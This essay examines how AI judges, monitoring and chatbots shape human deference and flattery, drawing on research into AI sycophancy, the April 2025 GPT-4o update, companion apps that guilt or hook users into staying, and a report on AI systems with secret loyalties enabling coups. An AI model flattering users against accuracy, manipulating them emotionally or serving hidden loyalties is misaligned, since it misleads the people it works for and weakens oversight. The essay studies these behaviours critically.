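An AI system that judges cases can have tendencies that work like tastes. If a language model scores a polite application above a blunt one containing the same facts, a dependant gains by being polite, and does best by writing to suit the model rather than the controller. The controller may not care about politeness and may not know that it raises the score.

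Controllers will be tempted to use such judges because they are cheap. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) had three graduate students and GPT-4o grade about four thousand picture captions. The students took an average of 54 hours each and cost \$6,480 in all, while GPT-4o cost \$11.67 plus a day of programming.

People present themselves differently when they know an AI will judge them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants, mostly about applying for jobs or college places. People who expected an AI assessor described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive. In one study, 1,138 people rated how analytically they approached tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.42 with no assessor, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI assessor, so the increase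 for an AI was more than twice the increase for a human.

The shift was small but could still decide who gets a job. If an employer had accepted only people who scored at least 6, about 27 per cent of participants would have passed with an AI assessor and failed with a human one. The 278 applicants for a real event-planning job advertised on the freelancing site Upwork showed a similar difference (4.41 for the AI, 4.02 for the human), although the researchers could not fully randomise who saw which version of the advertisement.

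Goergen and colleagues traced the shift to people's belief that AI values analysis above feeling. To test this, they had people rank analytical and intuitive words that described them, to win a place in a pool of research participants. The shift disappeared when the researchers first asked people why they might be wrong about what the algorithm was good at. When asked why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions, people presented themselves as more intuitive to the algorithm than to a human.

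Hume thought that worshippers credited their god with their own love of praise. These applicants instead credited the AI with tastes they thought a machine would have. Neither group needed evidence of what the judge wanted. The applicants began adapting to the AI even though the researchers had told them almost nothing about it.

Having a human make the final decision only partly reduced the effect of AI assessment on how people presented themselves. When Goergen and colleagues told participants that an AI would assess them first and a person would then decide, participants presented themselves as less analytical than for an AI alone but more analytical than for a human alone. If a controller promises that a person will always make the final decision, dependants may therefore study both the AI and the person.

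Almog and colleagues studied people's work rather than their descriptions of themselves. They recruited 208 Americans through the site Prolific to write captions for 20 photographs, and told half that ChatGPT would judge the captions and half that a graduate would. The best 30 per cent of captions for each picture earned a dollar. People writing for the AI wrote more (251 characters on average, against 229) in less time. They also pasted in text for 20 per cent of captions, against 10 per cent for people writing for a human. Among captions of equal length, both the human graders and the model rated those written for a human higher.

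The writers may also have misjudged the human graders. The researchers suspect that people kept their captions short because they thought a graduate would like concision. But an extra 100 characters was associated with about one more point out of nine from the human graders, and only half a point from ChatGPT. This does not prove that either judge was biased towards length, because the longer captions may have been better.

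Other tests have found such a bias. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues padded answers with reworded copies of points already made. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answers about nine times in ten, and GPT-4 less than one time in ten. Those models are now very old, and the gap between them suggests that better judges are harder to fool in this way. Better judges may still have subtler preferences, such as for a certain tone or for prose like their own.

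Human officials are also biased, usually more than a model is, but their biases differ. A manner that pleases one official annoys another, and an applicant whom one dislikes may do better with the next. If copies of a single model judge every case, its preferences apply to everybody. A tone that raised an applicant's chances by two percentage points would then be worth learning, because it would help in every dealing with the state for life, and worth teaching to children. Mill argued that women were raised to please men because everything they could hope for came through men. Parents whose children's prospects all depended on one model would have a similar reason to train them to please it, though only if its preferences stayed the same from one version to the next.

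The pasted captions are oddly reassuring, because many of those writers presumably got a chatbot to produce what they thought a chatbot would like. A tenant whose AI assistant writes her humble letters gets no practice in humility, and she may not even read them. The character argument applies only if people do the pleasing themselves, and they could delegate letters like these. It would be harder for an assistant to stand in for them in a video interview, or with a system that listens to them all day.

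Almog and colleagues also asked people how happy they felt when their judge gave them a high score, apart from the money. The average was 4.41 out of 5 for a human judge and 4.09 for ChatGPT. The difference is modest, but it suggests that people value approval for its own sake, and value it less when it comes from an AI. Mill thought that even upright people hide things from a superior because they fear losing his good opinion. People may care less about an AI's approval, and may try to please it only for what they can get.

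### A rating that nobody can explain

A wife could learn what pleased her husband by watching him, but people judged by an AI with secret criteria may not be able to learn much about how to meet them. For *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) spent over three years studying freelancers on an online labour platform through interviews, archives and his own observations as a registered user. The platform's rating algorithm affected which clients the freelancers could reach, but they could not find out what it measured.

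Rahman explained the background in *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021), on the Marxist Sociology Blog. The platform had used a simple five-star rating, which workers gamed until nearly everyone's score was close to perfect and useless to clients. It then introduced an algorithm that it did not explain. Some freelancers' scores fell after projects in which they could see nothing wrong. Those who thought they had worked out the system found it hard to confirm their theories, because the algorithm had changed or had treated other people differently. They had no way to appeal. Even the most successful freelancers could not understand the algorithm, and one compared it to getting a grade "based on criteria you didn't know about".

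Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores, and others limited what they did on the platform. How they reacted depended on how much they relied on the platform for work and on whether their scores had dropped. Those who relied on it and had seen their scores fall tried, for example, to persuade clients to deal with them elsewhere, although the platform could suspend their accounts for doing so. Those who relied on it less looked for other sources of work but had trouble finding any as good.

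A wife's habits of pleasing her husband grew because they worked at least some of the time. The freelancers got so little usable feedback that they could hardly have developed a reliable technique. They tried to decode the algorithm, avoid it or get away from it, none of which is servile. But they could get away, though with difficulty, and the platform lost money when they did. People under a single controller would have no other platform and no clients to take elsewhere. They could still experiment, or apply for as little as possible and hope not to attract a bad score. Both would probably make people anxious, and the second would also make them timid.

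### Being watched by a machine

Psychologists disagree about how people feel when an algorithm, rather than a person, monitors them. Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, found that people accept monitoring more readily when an algorithm does it. In one experiment, 117 students chose between two versions of an app that would track them while they took a test and send them advice. An algorithm ran one version, and a human analyst helped run the other. About 79 per cent chose the algorithm. In the laboratory afterwards, 17 per cent of those who thought an algorithm was tracking them mentioned worrying about being judged, compared with 36 per cent of those who thought a person was involved.

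In another experiment, 215 business students considered two job offers that differed only in whether an algorithm or a person analysed the data from a badge recording their social interactions. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their likelihood of accepting at 3.54 with the algorithm and 2.66 with the person. They expected to feel freer under the algorithm and to worry less about what others thought of them. Neither job was popular, and when the researchers gave a different sample the added option of a company that did not track its staff, people preferred that company.

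Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, found the reverse. In two of their experiments, students on a video call thought up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or an account labelled "AI Technology Feed" watched them. The researchers had set up the account themselves, and there was no AI. After three minutes, the watcher told the students they were not producing enough ideas. Students who believed an AI was watching criticised the surveillance more and performed worse.

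| | Raveendhran and Fast | Schlund and Zitek |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3,499 people, five experiments | 1,195 people, four experiments |
| What people did | Chose or rated kinds of tracking, mostly in advance | Recalled being watched, worked while watched, or imagined it |
| Sense of autonomy under an algorithm | Higher | Lower |
| Other reactions to the algorithm | More willing to accept tracking | More criticism and more intention to resist |

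Schlund and Zitek think the purpose of the tracking explains the conflict. A watch that counts its owner's steps to help her exercise gives her private information, and she can ignore its mistakes. If the count determines her insurance premium, she can't ignore them, and people doubt that an algorithm will make allowances. In their last experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre where an algorithm tracked them. They felt less loss of autonomy and resisted less when they were told that the tracking was meant to help them develop.

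This can't be the whole explanation, because Raveendhran and Fast also varied the purpose. They told some of 1,101 employed adults that an employer would use the data only for information, and told others that the employer would use it to make decisions. People were still more willing to accept the algorithm. Experience may explain some of the remaining difference. Most of Raveendhran and Fast's participants were predicting how tracking would feel, whereas a machine had just told the students on the video call to try harder.

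A controller that decides who gets housing is evaluating people, so Schlund and Zitek's results are probably the better guide. Neither team measured flattery, but people who stop worrying about anyone's opinion have less reason to ingratiate themselves, and people who complain about surveillance are not behaving like Mill's wives. Both sets of results therefore suggest that being watched by a machine is better for character than being watched by a person. But these students risked nothing by complaining, and resistance may look different when people could lose their homes for it. Schlund and Zitek quote a student who said she tried "to become like a mannequin" during tests monitored by cheating-detection software. She was trying to give the software nothing to misread, rather than to be liked.

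### A ruler who needs nobody's arms

Rules, ratings and monitoring all depend on the controller wanting something from the population. In *Emile*, Rousseau wrote that the only man who does his own will is one who does not need another man's help to do it. He thought that people who rule through the opinions of others are dependent too, because to lead their subjects, they have to behave in ways those subjects like. He illustrated this with an old joke about the Athenian general Themistocles, who said that his little boy was the master of Greece, because the boy governed his mother, she governed Themistocles, Themistocles governed the Athenians, and the Athenians governed the Greeks.

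Others could please, persuade or bribe each person in the chain between a ruler and the public. Rousseau advised people to avoid depending on others by wanting only what they could get with their own two arms. AI may offer rulers another way to avoid that dependence, by letting them acquire any number of systems that nobody else controls to do the work.

Anyone who wanted to seize or keep power has so far needed help from many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that this check disappears if AI systems can do these people's jobs. The report describes systems built to be loyal to one leader instead of to the law, and secret loyalties that an insider might plant in systems that officially serve someone else. It is about coups, not character,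 and no ruler has such a workforce yet. But the change it describes would also affect what dependants could gain by pleasing anyone.

Putting AI systems between the controller and the public would remove people who can soften an order. A sergeant may choose not to enforce an order against a family he knows, and a clerk may lose a file on purpose. This discretion has all the faults Wollstonecraft disliked, but it is often the only mercy available to people under a cruel ruler.

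Placing AI systems between the ruler and the public would also leave most people with little to offer the ruler in exchange for good treatment. The Highland gentleman who took 800 men to war in 1745 needed them to be willing to go. People whose work a ruler needs can get decent treatment by doing it, without having to be charming, and keep some self-respect. A ruler whose machines farm, build and fight doesn't need that work. People could still offer company, admiration, gratitude and amusement, which were more or less what the wives Mill described had to trade with once law and custom had shut them out of other occupations. Even some of these might lose their value if AI could praise its owner convincingly.

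The controller might neglect most of the population, leaving them little reason to fawn. Suppose that responsiveness in the formula for the gain from pleasing falls from 0.2 to 0.02 because the controller wants almost nothing from anybody. With a one per cent chance of being noticed and an effort valued at 5, flattery is worthwhile only if the stake exceeds 25,000, ten times the earlier threshold. If AI monitoring raises visibility to 0.9, the threshold drops to about 278. People might well flatter such a controller to keep the only flat available to them, though they would not do so to get a better one.

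AI might change the middle ranks most. Most of the documented flatterers of distant rulers were senators, ministers and provincial leaders, whose offices the ruler needed people to fill. If AI fills those offices, it removes both the flatterers and the prizes they competed for. Only a small circle around the controller would then have much reason to flatter, but that reason would be very strong.

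Ordinary people may also have had less power to lose than it seems. In the sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a despot depends on his subjects' taxes and obedience, so they could bring him down by withholding both. Pettit considers this a fallacy. Each subject obeys because they expect the others to, and they have no plan that would let them all expect one another to stop. Their cooperation was a source of power, but they could rarely use it together. Generals and senior officials, being fewer, could coordinate more easily, and AI would take that ability from them too.

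A ruler who relies on AI for everything may not remain the controller for long. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, observes that delegation works because the person who delegates can monitor the agent, assess its work and take the authority back. If the agent is far more capable, the relationship may reverse, with the agent understanding the person much better than the person understands it. Rost is writing about a superintelligence that citizens put in charge of a limited task, but a dictator would face the same difficulty. His subjects might then spend years trying to please a man who no longer controlled the AI, or who never had because it was secretly loyal to an engineer.

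### Whether an AI official can make anyone inferior

Suppose a woman has to write a grovelling letter to an AI system to keep her flat. Whether this makes her anybody's inferior depends on who is right in a dispute between Kolodny and Pettit, and AI intermediaries make that dispute harder to settle.

Kolodny thinks people cannot be inferior to a state but can be inferior to its officials, because the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". He also thinks a person can be inferior only to another human being. An AI official is not a human being, so on his view the woman cannot be inferior to the system that reads her letter.

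A woman who depends on an AI system may still be inferior to the person who owns it. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks that greater power puts one person below another if the stronger party exercises or endorses it, or if the weaker party submits to it. Endorsing includes exploiting the power, for instance "by accepting placating gifts". Submitting includes showing fear or gratitude, even insincerely. For Kolodny, giving and accepting flattery therefore help create inferiority as well as reflect it. An owner who sets the system to reward grateful letters is accepting placating gifts through a machine. Kolodny also requires the two people to have a genuine relationship. The owner has never met the woman, but that may not rule out such a relationship, since most kings never met most of their subjects.

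The case is less clear if the system tends to reward gratitude but nobody asked it to. The owner has not welcomed the letter and may not know that it exists. The woman has still humbled herself, and although on this theory there may be no one she has humbled herself before, I doubt that would comfort her much.

Kolodny has a partial answer. He also counts people as subordinated when they have less power than others over third parties, or when others are held in higher regard for no good reason. If an AI official consistently favours people who write in a certain style, they may come to rank above people who cannot write that way. The AI official would then have made some natural persons inferior to others without being anybody's superior itself.

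Pettit replies that an agent can dominate people without ranking above them or being very sophisticated. In his example, a local council makes its own plans, while the lifeguards it hires follow a few ready-made ones, such as how to help a swimmer with cramp or one caught in a current. The lifeguards would still dominate the bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. Pettit's examples are people and groups, and extending them to AI takes a further step, but a system that can refuse anyone housing at will seems much more like those lifeguards than like a locked door. Rost applies Pettit's test to a superintelligent governor and reaches the same conclusion as Sparrow.

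The two philosophers also disagree about how the problem can be solved. Pettit thinks only law or something like it can end domination, whereas subordination, as he reads Kolodny, can end through a change of attitude on either side. His example is Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If subordination were the whole problem, Torvald could end it by being entirely well-disposed and perhaps regretting his power, or Nora could end it by treating him with indifference or defiance.

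Pettit objects that Kolodny's account makes the weaker party partly to blame for being inferior, since she could have refused to submit. The objection is stronger when a machine reads the letters. Nora could hope that defiance would change Torvald's mind. The woman with the flat could send the system a rude letter and, by Kolodny's account, stop being the owner's inferior in one respect. But the system would score the letter like any other, and she might lose her home.

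## AI systems that flatter people or invite their deference

The woman who has to write a grovelling letter to keep her flat is in much the same position as the wives Mill described. Most people who use a chatbot today are closer to the husband's position. They don't need to please it, and it often tells them they are right, clever or brave. AI researchers use the term sycophancy for a system's tendency to agree with or praise users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

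In the character argument, the weaker party flatters the stronger one. A chatbot flatters its user even though the user is much weaker than whoever runs the chatbot. This might spare users the damage that Wollstonecraft saw in wives but expose them to the damage she saw in husbands. But some AI systems also lead their users to submit to them, and those users behave more like wives.

### How training on approval produces flattery

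Developers have usually trained chatbots in stages. They first train a model to predict text on a vast collection of writing. People then compare pairs of the model's answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a preference model, which scores answers by how much people would probably like them. Finally, developers adjust the first model so that it writes answers with higher scores.

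Training an AI system on human ratings can produce flattery even if nobody wants it. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters choose that one 55 times in 100. A preference model trained on their choices will learn to score agreement slightly higher. Training the system to get the highest score then favours agreeing every time, rather than 55 times in 100. Raters also reward accuracy, which favours disagreeing when the user is wrong, so the outcome depends on which they reward more.

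Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five early assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument or a poem more when the user claimed to have written it. When users replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", one assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent.

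To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data for 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive each answer was. They then estimated how much each feature affected which answer people had preferred. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most influential, and truthfulness also helped. When the researchers selected answers more strongly for high scores from Claude 2's preference model, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

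A newer study from Meta suggests that human raters are less to blame for sycophancy than they had seemed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. They examined three collections of human ratings, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used. In that collection, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent, and the rest were ties. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

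On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers to their own questions, voters favoured agreement by 23.4 percentage points, even with mistaken claims about morals and relationships. In a collection designed to represent diverse values across five countries, raters slightly disfavoured agreement. People may be more willing to reward flattery when it is addressed to them.

Developers now also use AI systems as judges in training, and these judges can introduce flattery too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model on 20 such sets of instructions, and on 20 sets that rewarded the opposite qualities.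 Training on the first 20 sets led to wrongly agreeing with users 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for the other 20. The difference is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce one. Values picked at random moved the results in both directions.

Giving the models information about the user had a larger effect. When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question, the rate at which the models wrongly agreed rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The models also wrongly agreed with 34 per cent of messages whose writers seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, but with only 14 per cent of those whose writers seemed open to it. Husbands who disliked disagreement presumably got more deference too.

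Adam Smith's tradesman had too many customers for flattering any one of them to be worthwhile. A chatbot company has far more customers, and each matters even less to it, but its model has to write an answer anyway, so adding a compliment takes almost no extra effort. In the formula for the gain from pleasing, *c* falls nearly to zero, and flattery can be worthwhile even when only a single subscription is at stake. Users are flattered because they have a little power over the company through their ability to press a disapproval button or stop paying. An unchecked controller that didn't need their approval would not have this reason to flatter them.

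### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known case, OpenAI accidentally made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic with an update released on 24 and 25 April 2025. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also noted that the model's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, which fits the later results on profiles.

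OpenAI did not catch the problem in testing. The new version did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reaction. This is one company's early account of its own mistake, without published data, though it is more credible because the admission goes against the company's interest. Any developer could make the same mistake, because people who enjoy flattery will report that the product has improved.

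### What flattery does to the people who receive it

The most thorough experiments on flattered users come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49 per cent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases on average.

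The researchers then asked 800 Americans to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half used a version of GPT-4o that took their side, and the rest used one that did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, those with the flattering version rated how right they had been 1.04 points higher. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel and read a single reply. When they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a supportive one.

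Telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than a person made them trust it less, but did not make the flattery less effective. Participants also rated the flattering answers as better and were 13 per cent more inclined to come back with similar questions. This greater willingness to return is the "dependence" in the paper's title, and it is far weaker than a wife's dependence on her husband, since nobody in the experiments needed the chatbot.

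Some of the difference may have come from the comparison chatbot's scolding rather than the other chatbot's flattery. According to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the researchers instructed the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They had considered a neutral chatbot, but found that people often took its answers as approval.

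*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, whose replies had any approving language removed. In the main experiment, 1,364 American adults either had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks, with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Those who used the flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with other people as before. The most likely reason for the lower satisfaction is that the flattering chatbot had begun to compete with other people as a source of understanding. People who used the neutral chatbot felt that the humans in their lives understood them better than it did,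 by 0.56 points, but among those who used the flattering one the gap was only 0.13.

Another 592 people discussed a problem with a chatbot and then thought about raising it with a friend, relative or partner. After talking to a flattering version of the chatbot, they expected that making that person understand would take more effort, and they felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small, about a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation.

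People tend to pick flattery when given a choice. When 500 participants tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, 54.6 per cent most wanted to keep talking to the flattering one. They said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they did not think its advice was more useful than the others'.

People can recognise flattery when asked to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than restrained ones. But people seeking advice may not look for it. Cheng and colleagues found that participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one, and that flattery worked better on those who thought the adviser was objective.

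Users may also react badly when an AI doesn't flatter them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that users rated an objective AI 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly flattering one 4.47. The ordinary version's score did not differ significantly from those of the flattering versions. Masters who receive constant deference supposedly come to see plain speaking as an insult. The objective AI's lower rating looks like a mild form of the same reaction, although that AI may simply have been curt.

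### Whether users resemble the flattered husband

Mill thought that living with someone who always gave way made a husband arrogant. Cheng's participants became surer of themselves and less ready to apologise after a single conversation, which is the kind of change he would have expected. But when Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a more general arrogance after three weeks, users of the flattering chatbot were no less humble about their opinions than users of the neutral one, and no more likely to think themselves better than the average person. They rated themselves a little higher against the particular people in their lives, but this difference could easily have been chance. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's view less.

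Three weeks is very short compared with a marriage, and Mill's husbands had learned to expect deference since boyhood. The chatbots may also have been too easy to ignore. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of what users wrote about ChatGPT's flattery, found that many thought it irritating rather than harmful. Only about 0.26 per cent worried that it gave people an inflated sense of their own importance. The flattery may still have had this effect on them, since conceited people rarely complain about being conceited.

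The larger difference is in power. A wife agreed with her husband and then did what he wanted, because the law gave her little choice. A chatbot agrees with a tenant that his rent is outrageous, but his rent doesn't change. His friends and his landlord can still tell him he is wrong, and they have no reason to give way. Ibrahim's results suggest how this check might fail over time. If people come to find their friends tiring compared with a chatbot, they may take fewer quarrels to anyone who would disagree with them.

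A wife flattered her husband to get something from him, and sometimes succeeded. A chatbot's flattery instead benefits its owner, who already has more power than the user, by winning the user's trust and repeat visits. Like the wives Mill described, a chatbot can seem to have no will but the user's, while its owner decides what it will say, what it costs and whether it will exist next month. The user may therefore feel important to the chatbot without having any influence over the people who run it.

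An unchecked controller might find flattery useful, because people who felt heard and admired every day might ask for less actual say in how they lived. No experiment has tested this, and the protests over GPT-4o's withdrawal are evidence against it. GPT-4o had a reputation for flattery, yet some of its users still campaigned against OpenAI's decision to withdraw it.

### Users who put the system above themselves

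People also behave unequally with AI in ways that don't involve flattery. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations on the company's Claude.ai service from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out plainly irrelevant conversations, such as technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest. To protect users' privacy, the researchers read summaries rather than the conversations themselves.

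The researchers were looking for what they call disempowerment. A conversation disempowers people if it leads them to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. A transcript can usually show only that this might happen, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for it.

| What the researchers looked for | How often |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort a person's picture of reality | 0.076% of conversations |
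| Signs that a person had actually acted on distorted beliefs or adopted them | 0.048% |
| Signs that a person had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| User treats the AI as a supreme authority | More than 1 in 10,000, but much rarer than severe vulnerability |

These rates are low, but large services handle many conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, the researchers' illustrative figure, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means that users treat the AI as a supreme authority in 10,000 conversations daily. The risk also varied by topic, with about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle having moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development.

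In the severe cases of deference, some users called Claude "Master" and themselves its servant or dog. They asked permission for ordinary decisions, told it that it knew better, and asked it to command or punish them. At least some of this was play, though it resembles what Wollstonecraft feared most for wives. The summaries mention creative role-play and "pet-play", and readers of a transcript can't always tell whether a person who writes "I submit" means it. Users most often gave Claude the milder role of expert, mentor or adviser.

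The study also found the reverse arrangement, in which users made Claude call *them* "Master" and follow scripts of obedience. The researchers' classifier flagged these conversations by mistake, but they were the second most common type among the 539 conversations in this part of the analysis. Users of the same product therefore acted out both roles in the character argument. The researchers suggest that playing the master might inflate people's sense of their own authority, though they did not measure this.

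None of these users depended on Claude for housing or medicine, and Claude could not reward them for submitting, so the stake in the formula for the gain from pleasing was close to zero. They seem to have submitted because they wanted direction or comfort, or enjoyed the game, and the formula includes none of these motives. Their deference therefore needs a different explanation from a wife's deference to her husband, and it would continue even if the controller had no discretion.

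Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. They also became more common in the ratings data between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not establish why, but different people may have started giving feedback.

The method also covers only one company's product in one week. It treats each conversation separately, so it cannot follow a person who becomes more submissive over several months. The classifier was within one severity level of human raters more than 95 per cent of the time, but that still leaves room for error when the cases are this rare. The researchers add that deference is not always harmful, since people properly defer to doctors.

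### Companions that ask people to stay

Some companion apps openly ask users for consideration. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, noticed that many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, and tested how apps respond. They had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations on six apps and end each one with a farewell. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies were attempts to keep the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never made such an attempt. The farewells came after only four exchanges, so the apps could not have been responding to a long relationship.

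The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, an AI companion the team had built, and say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, five of them modelled on the apps' replies. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average messages sent afterwards | Polite replies, among people who kept writing |
|---|---|---|
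| An ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | Not measured |
| There is one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 22% |
| Jessie grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 1.59 | 44% |
| Jessie complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 39% |
| The user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 55% |
| Jessie exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 54% |

Every appeal kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye, and the appeal to curiosity worked best. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. Anger explained some of the extra messages, because people stayed to tell Jessie off. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the appeal to curiosity worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it did not depend on closeness.

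The polite replies are more relevant to the character argument. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after one of the appeals. Three quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, but 42.8 per cent were courteous about it. One answered Jessie's fear of being left alone with "You have been more than enough", and told her to take care of herself. Some offered to come back later that evening even after Jessie had supposedly grabbed their arm.

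These people were soothing a machine even though it could do nothing to them. Of all the behavior in these experiments, this is the closest to a wife managing her husband's moods. But the 250 included only people who had chosen to reply, so the share among all participants was lower. The needy and reproachful messages also drew the politest answers but didn't keep people for long, so most people were apparently trying to leave without being rude.

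When 1,137 others read one of the exchanges and imagined using the app, the needy and coercive messages made them much likelier to want to stop using it and to warn other people. The appeal to curiosity had no such cost. A company that could lose customers would therefore learn to use hooks that people do not resent. A controller whose dependants could not leave would have less reason to avoid the cruder ones. (China's rules on companion services would forbid both.)

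### Whether people learn to please the machine

None of these studies shows people learning over time to please an AI system. The job applicants who described themselves as more analytical to an AI assessor were adapting to it, but only once and based on beliefs they already had. Jessie's polite users had learned their manners from dealing with other people. The Anthropic researchers hypothesize that users attached to an AI might put pleasing it before their own interests, but they don't report how often this happens.

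The character argument depends on people forming a lasting habit of flattery, rather than just being polite occasionally. Researchers could test this directly by giving an AI system real discretion over something people wanted, such as a weekly bonus, and having them deal with it for several months. They could then watch how the same people treated a human manager when flattery would gain them nothing. Nobody seems to have done this, perhaps because it would take a long time and might harm the participants if the hypothesis were right.

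There is better evidence that being flattered by a chatbot carries over into people's dealings with each other. People who had discussed a real quarrel with a flattering chatbot were less willing to apologise than those who had used a critical one, and people who talked to a flattering chatbot for three weeks became a little less satisfied with their dealings with others. These changes bear on the part of the argument about masters. They are small, and most of the studies measured feelings and intentions instead of later behaviour, but they suggest that a machine's manner can affect how people feel about dealing with each other, even when nobody has power over the user.

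### Rules against sycophancy and how well they work

When OpenAI released its April 2025 update, its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The rule failed because nobody had turned it into a test that a model had to pass. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that it was worrying to see the company release a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company had written down.

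OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay one, even when users' ratings looked good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, it also promised to change the model's training and the standing instructions it receives. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) had already reported modest success with a similar method, extra training on examples in which the truth of a statement had nothing to do with the user's opinion. On questions with no correct answer, the models then repeated the user's view up to 10 per cent less often.

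The most recent comparison, by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, suggests that developers can now do far better, though not all do. It tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as well as older ones. Without any information about the user, the models wrongly agreed with 0.18 to 47.88 per cent of the test messages, and some of the Claude models were close to zero. Adding a user's profile raised the rate for every model, by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for the older GPT-4o Mini.

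A difference that large makes sycophancy look more like something developers choose to tolerate than an unavoidable result of training. But the test used invented users and single replies, and real conversations are longer and messier. In Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, sycophantic agreement was the most common way the AI risked distorting someone's beliefs. Many of those exchanges escalated as users sought approval for an idea, received it and built on it. The researchers also found that a preference model Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering one.

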